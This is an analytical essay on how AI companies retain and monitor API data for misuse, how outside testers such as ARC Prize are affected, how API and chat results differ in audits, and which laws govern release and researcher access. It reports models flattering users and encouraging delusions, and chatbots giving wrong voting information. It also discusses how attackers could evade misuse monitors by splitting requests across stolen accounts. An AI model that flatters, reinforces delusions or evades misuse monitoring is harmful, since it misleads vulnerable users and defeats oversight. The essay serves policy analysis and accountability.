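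That is also very little evidence on which to suspend a customer. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had not explained how it would handle false positives. OpenAI's cyber monitor had produced many of them in testing. With ordinary logs, OpenAI's staff can read the conversation and see that the monitor was wrong, but under Private Safety Processing a wrongly flagged customer may have to hand over the text it wanted to keep private.

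### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

A day after OpenAI's preview, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. Anthropic announced the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, alongside Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important.

The customer can keep the monitoring data in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any flags directly to the customer, whose own staff review them. This suits companies that must follow strict rules about who can see privileged legal material or drug safety reports.

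Customers can also encrypt the data with their own keys. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains how such keys work elsewhere in Claude. The customer creates a key in its cloud provider's key service, Anthropic uses it, and the provider logs each use. The customer can therefore see when Anthropic uses the key, and could presumably revoke Anthropic's access to it. Holding the key doesn't keep Anthropic's software from reading the text.

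Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are three separate options. A bank that chose only customer storage would keep its own logs but would not rule out review by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic doesn't charge for any of the options, though the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use its Fable models with plain ZDR. This is hard to reconcile with its statement a few weeks earlier that retention was essential. Anthropic could reply that the exception is less risky than it seems, because it limits the exception mainly to customers' internal applications, still runs its real-time classifiers on all traffic, and can withdraw the exception after misuse. Even so, Anthropic was willing to go without a record of these customers' requests for several months to keep their business.

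### What customers could get by late November

| Arrangement | Where the text is kept | Who holds the keys | Who can read it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic | Anthropic, by default | Reviewers Anthropic approves | In force |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud, if it chooses | The customer, if it chooses | The customer's staff, if it chooses fully automated review | Rolling out in phases |
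| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage | The customer | The customer's staff | In OpenAI's documentation, for approved customers |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's servers | Not stated | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it | In OpenAI's documentation, for customers OpenAI notifies |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI's servers | Not stated | OpenAI's staff, for flagged content | In OpenAI's documentation, for customers OpenAI notifies |

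OpenAI had promised a technical white paper in September, and its documentation now refers readers to an appendix of that paper. Customers who want ZDR with Private Safety Processing must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

According to the same documentation, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer if it gives written notice. It then either keeps the text in encrypted logs that its staff don't review (Private Retention) or, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, keeps flagged text that its staff may read (Safety Retention). In August, OpenAI had described text on its own servers as encrypted with customers' keys, but when describing Private Retention it doesn't specify who holds the keys.

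Private Retention may also keep too little data to detect an attack split across several requests. OpenAI's policy allows it to retain flagged content and a sample of requests. Suppose it keeps a random 10% of requests and flags none of the five in the example. The chance that it keeps at least two of them is 1 − 0.9^5 − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9^4, or about 8%. OpenAI would do much better if it sampled whole accounts.

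Anthropic was further behind. In late November it still described Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as rolling out in phases, and it warned on the request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, that applying did not guarantee access. It had extended the temporary zero-data-retention offer to Fable 5.2. Subscribers who are not enterprise customers remain under the June rule, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

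### ARC Prize and Fable 5

Storing customers' data also affects outside testers, because a secret test is less useful once copies of it exist elsewhere. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs three generations of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI. The first two use grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 uses simple games whose rules the model has to work out.

The ARC Prize Foundation sends unpublished tasks to companies' APIs to produce its verified scores. It requires a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement with every company it tests, but still calls these tasks "semi-private" because it accepts that some may leak over time. If leaked tasks ended up in training data, a later model could score well by reproducing answers from that data.

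The foundation therefore declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 in June, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported. It promised to post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Anthropic's promise not to train on stored data should have made the risk small, but the foundation had no way to check it. Other evaluators also withheld proprietary prompts because of the retention rule. Fable 5's filters also hindered testing by blocking some questions, and the US government's directive soon took the model offline.

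In July, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* still listed Fable's ARC-AGI-3 test as pending. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July without the 30-day rule, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model had verified scores on all three tests that day.

ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but none on ARC-AGI-3. Fable 5.1 also has no ARC-AGI-3 score, while Fable 5.2 has scores on all three tests, including 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3.

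The list gives each model's release date but not its test date, so it is unclear how long the Fable 5 results were delayed. The temporary ZDR offer in September is a likely explanation for the change. But the foundation already had some results by late July, when The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that ARC Prize put "Fable-class" models at around 20% on ARC-AGI-3. Those results might have come from public tasks or from a separate agreement.

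Epoch AI typed its secret mathematics problems into chat apps. ARC Prize's policy would not allow this, because consumer ChatGPT does not offer zero data retention. A tester that requires zero data retention therefore cannot do verified testing until the API opens.

A tester using zero data retention (ZDR) also cannot use some API features. OpenAI's tools for running evaluations and sending requests in batches are not eligible for ZDR, so the tester has to use the standard interfaces and its own software.

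### What customers still have to trust

Both new designs can keep the AI company's employees from routinely reading customers' text, but the company's software still has to decrypt the text to check it. This was the main criticism in the DeepLearning.AI comparison. When the comparison was published, neither company had explained how its software would read data the company said it could not see, disclosed its criteria for unsafe use, or published an independent audit.

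Remote attestation could let customers check some of this. The AI company runs its software in a sealed part of a processor that is designed to keep out even the machine's owner. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it. The customer's program compares the fingerprint with a public record and sends data only if they match. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that uses this method to run AI models on Intel and NVIDIA hardware already on sale.

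Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, thinks they can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. But Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are awkward because each one changes the fingerprint, and a company has to update a misuse monitor often to keep up with attackers.

A fingerprint also identifies the software without showing what it does. Somebody has to read the code to find that out, but publishing a monitor's code would help attackers evade it. The company could have an auditor inspect the code in confidence, or publish only the part that limits what leaves the sealed area.

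Anthropic's design relies on customers to act on flags about their own use. That makes sense for a bank, which wants to know if a thief has its API key or an employee is misusing an agent. But if criminals got a front company through the eligibility checks, the flags would warn them that they had been detected. Anthropic has not explained how much it learns when a flag goes to a customer. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI also receives a signal.

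Attackers can also divide their work among several customers' accounts, as the French-speaking hacktivist did by switching between stolen keys. Each victim's storage would then hold a few harmless-looking requests. Anthropic says that good detection compares activity across accounts. To do that, its monitor would have to combine text from different customers' storage, which a bank might not allow. Comparing only the alerts wouldn't work, because harmless-looking requests don't produce any.

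Customers who store the logs also take on a legal risk. In The New York Times' copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never stored their data. Logs would exist under either new design, and neither company has said whether a court could demand them from the customer in a suit against the AI company.

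### Releasing the API before the problem is solved

Anthropic put Fable 5 in its API on launch day, months before it had any of this new technology, by requiring every customer to accept data storage. A company can therefore monitor patterns across requests without delaying the API, if it is willing to lose some customers. Under its own terms, OpenAI could take a milder approach by opening the API to everyone with ordinary 30-day logs and making ZDR customers wait until it could monitor them.

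Data retention may have contributed to the one-day delay of GPT-5.5 in the API. OpenAI's special arrangements with some high-volume customers could include keeping flagged content, and large companies don't agree to that without negotiation. But this would explain a delay only for those customers, since developers on the default terms had already accepted 30-day logs.

Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are therefore most useful for customers who cannot accept storage by the AI company. If those customers trust the company's software, and the company trusts large customers to act on their own flags, there is less need to delay their access for the sake of monitoring. A small nonprofit may struggle to meet the technical requirements, even though its tests may be as harmless as grid puzzles. Granting plain ZDR on launch day would be simpler for a few known testers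 like ARC Prize.

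## What the gap does to public accountability

A company is publicly accountable for an AI model if outsiders can check its claims, someone has to answer for the model's failures, and a rule or remedy applies when it fails. Delaying API access mainly makes it harder for outsiders to check the claims. The other two conditions depend more on who built the product that failed and on how the law defines a release.

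### Checking claims after launch day

When a company launches a model, it publishes benchmark scores and safety results, which customers and journalists use to compare the model with its rivals. Outsiders can't rerun most of these tests during an API delay, so they must trust the results unless an invited tester has repeated them. Deep research took a long time to reach the API, and until it did, people had to decide whether to pay for it without independent checks of its results.

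A late check may also measure a different model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT's models respond to a simulated user who is drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. They compared their results with earlier ones from SpiralBench, the benchmark they adapted. In mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 launched, the API version of its chat model showed about ten times as much harmful behavior (such as flattery and encouraging delusions) as helpful behavior (such as pushing back). In early October, tests of the same API name with the same 14 opening prompts found roughly the opposite ratio. If OpenAI had first opened the API in October, outsiders would have found a fairly safe model and missed the August behavior. A longer delay therefore makes it more important for the company to keep the launch version available.

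### Two audits of election answers

Even when testers get API access without delay, a company can still dispute their results by saying that API tests don't describe the product people use. Companies have said this about two audits of what AI models tell voters.

The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, tested AI models' answers to election questions in January 2024. More than 40 election officials and AI experts asked 26 questions that a voter might ask. Software sent each question to GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral through their APIs, and the experts rated the 130 answers. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, most raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. No model correctly explained that Texas bars campaign hats at polling places. Four of the five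 wrongly said that voter registration in Nevada closes weeks before an election, although the state allows same-day registration.

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, called the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers. He said that when Meta gave the same prompts to Meta AI, its product for the public, most answers directed users to official election information. Google also said its API might perform differently from its chatbot. Anthropic had announced a pop-up that would send voters to a nonpartisan website, but said the pop-up would not appear in the API.

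Meta's objection about Meta AI was fair, but it did not excuse Llama 2's answers. Web chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe used Llama 2, so voters could get its answers without knowing which model produced them. Meta's guide made developers responsible for assessing the risks of their applications and did not mention elections. If one of those apps gave a voter a wrong deadline, Meta could blame the developer, who could in turn blame the model.

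Press coverage made the distinction between chatbots and APIs easy to miss. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) referred to chatbots in its headline and explained only further down that querying APIs doesn't exactly represent how people use chatbots.

Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, ran the second audit before the November 2026 midterms for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It put real voter questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that 13.9% of the October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Claude gave such answers to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. For example, when asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional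 district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic responded that IFPG had done part of its research through the API, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said a separate internal study had found Claude's API and web answers comparable. NPR's report doesn't include figures from that study or name the safeguards Anthropic meant, so readers can't tell who is right.

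Anthropic's objection is plausible, because companies build election safeguards into their chat products. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a partnership with the nonprofit Democracy Works to show voting locations and registration rules to Americans who ask about them. An audit that used only OpenAI's API could miss that information.

Testing whether such safeguards explain Claude's errors would take little work. Suppose Claude gets a third of voting questions wrong through the API, and its web safeguards halve that rate. If the answers are independent, about 105 questions in each channel would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At two minutes a question, one person could collect the web answers by hand in three and a half hours, though checking them would take longer. Anthropic or IFPG could publish a comparison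 of this size, including every answer.

### Comparing the two channels directly

Researchers rely heavily on APIs, so whether API results describe the chat product matters well beyond elections. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. In 96% of those studies, researchers tested models mainly through APIs.

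In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chat app. Between March and May 2026, they ran nine benchmarks covering a wide range of tasks. They sent each question to the API and the app within seconds of each other, and asked it five times in fresh sessions. All seven systems scored lower in chat, by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and the API versions were more consistent from one try to the next. GPT-5.4 Thinking lost 4.6 points, about as much as separated GPT-5.3 from GPT-5.4 in the API.

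The models' ranking also sometimes differed between the API and chat. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API, but Haiku was slightly ahead in chat. Someone who used API scores to choose a chat model could pick the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat results in the API by adding system prompts that people had circulated online. The average size of the gap, counting differences in both directions, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the sampling and reasoning settings didn't close it either. The researchers could not confirm that the app and the API ran the same version of the model, so a difference between versions may explain some of the gap.

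These results make it risky to assume that a chat product is more accurate than the API, but they don't settle the dispute over Claude's election answers. Wang and colleagues turned off web search in ChatGPT and Claude to keep the comparison fair. Someone asking about a registration deadline may well have search on, and a good search could correct an outdated answer.

Sycophancy is also usually worse in chat than in the API. Klem and Peters collected 57,000 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek to Reddit posts about personal conflicts. In the largest difference they found, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 7.56 times as high in chat as in the API. At that ratio, a model that was sycophantic half the time in the API would be sycophantic about 88% of the time in chat.

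DeepSeek was an exception on one measure. When given the same conflict from each side, its API version told both people that they were not at fault in 82.3% of cases, compared with 43% for its chat version. An API audit would have made DeepSeek's chatbot look much worse than it was.

Kirgis and colleagues also found differences in both directions when they tested long conversations about delusions. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and ChatGPT was worse. The mismatch is more troubling because OpenAI offers the API model names used in the study so that researchers can evaluate the models in ChatGPT. The study had only 14 conversations for each model and channel, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

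Chat products seem to be more restrictive than APIs on sensitive topics. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT and Gemini with 100 statements about subjects such as religion, politics and crime. An AI judge classified 18% of each product's web answers as moderated, compared with 13% of ChatGPT's API answers and 9% of Gemini's. This is fairly weak evidence, because the judge agreed with the human raters less than half the time on moderation.

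Other work has found gaps on less familiar measures. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 gave a pseudoscientific claim an average score of 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, with higher scores meaning more acceptance. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern was the reverse, with 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. The gaps persist in newer models. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compared seven models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on psychological questionnaires and found lower hostility scores through the API.

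The gap between API and chat results varies with the model and the behavior being tested, so no standard correction can turn an API result into a chat result. A company that objects to an API-based audit for this reason has a valid point, but it still has to show that its chat product does better. Even if a company opens its API on launch day, outsiders have to test the chat app separately.

### What an audit needs to bind a company

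Auditors could make their results harder to dismiss by fixing the questions and grading rules in advance, then testing the chat app and the API on the same day, with web search and other default features left on in the app. They should record the model, subscription plan and date, and publish every answer. A company that thinks the audit missed a safeguard could then name the safeguard and publish its own results on the same questions. Meta did rerun the 2024 prompts, but it told Proof News only that "the majority" of answers pointed to official sources, and gave no percentage.

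NPR ran its own test of chatbots, posing as three invented New York voters with different politics. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and Gemini all declined at first to recommend candidates, but all except Gemini produced a list after two or three prompts. The companies can't easily blame the API for this result. However, three invented voters in one state are too few to show how often chatbots give such recommendations.

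Even a convincing audit doesn't oblige a company to act. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers, but that was its own choice. To bind a company, an audit needs the backing of a regulator, court or contract, with its method accepted before anyone knows the results. Whoever enforces it also needs the power to set a deadline and order a remedy, such as sending all voting questions to official websites. For elections, the deadline has to be short. NPR published its report on 2 November, the day before the midterms, too late to help anyone who had already missed a registration deadline.

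Accountability also requires someone to be responsible for fixing the problem. An API delay helps with this because, while it lasts, the model runs almost entirely in its maker's own products. After the API opens, a failure may come from the model, a developer's system prompt or the data their app retrieves. One fair division would make the maker responsible for the model's default behavior and the developer responsible for anything they changed.

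### When legal duties begin

Under the EU's AI Act, a company's duties for a new general-purpose model start when it places the model on the market, and a chat release counts even if API access comes later. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines placing on the market as "first availability on the Union market, whether via APIs, downloads, cloud services" or other means, including integration into applications. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples, which include both an API and a model "integrated into a chatbot which is accessible through a web interface". The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Commission.

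California's rule has much the same effect. *California SB 53* (2025) created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, under which a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. ChatGPT subscribers are third parties who use the model, so a chat release counts as deployment. A limited release to paying companies probably does too, unless they are mainly evaluating the model.

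A developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model (DLA Piper, 2025). For GPT-5.5, the report was due by the day of the ChatGPT launch, not the day the API opened, so delaying the API gives a company no extra time to publish. But opening the API later does not obviously make a model new or substantially modified, so the company may not owe a second report, even if the API has different safeguards. OpenAI updated its GPT-5.5 system card anyway, but a less transparent company might not.

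New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, both take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These duties depend more on the developer's size than on whether it releases a model through chat or an API, so withholding the API is unlikely to postpone them. A chat launch probably counts as a release in both states for any duty tied to one, since their laws closely resemble California's.

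The consequences of a company breaking its promises are less clear. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. They graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes a violation hard to prove. The frameworks also deal with catastrophic risks, so a company whose chatbot gave voters the wrong deadline would not be violating its framework, even if a good audit caught the error.

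### Whether researchers have a right of access

None of these laws gives independent researchers a general right to use a model through an API. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, though Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't specify what that means in practice. Companies that sign also agree to give independent evaluators free access, which can be through an API, to their most capable models already on the market, and not to retaliate against those who test and publish in good faith.

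This commitment would be useful during an API delay, because it applies to models already on the market in a chat product. But each company sets its own criteria for choosing evaluators and only has to accept an "adequate" number. If a company turns down a university lab, the code gives the lab no right to demand an API key.

The state laws rely more on disclosure. Under SB 53, large developers must summarize how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they don't have to involve any. Illinois will go further and require annual independent audits of large developers starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors may see valuable internal records that API customers can't, but that doesn't help a linguist or a hospital that wants to run its own tests.

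The federal proposals pending in December 2026 focus on giving the government access, as the June executive order did. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of them appears to give independent researchers a right to API access during or after a delay.

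The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right of access to some social media data, and their experience suggests how lawmakers should write a similar right for AI. Wang and colleagues cite an audit of the access Meta and TikTok provide under that law as evidence that the data a platform supplies may not match what its users see. A right to use only an AI company's API would have the same weakness. To let researchers check what the public gets, the right would have to include the chat product and allow them to test it with scripts.
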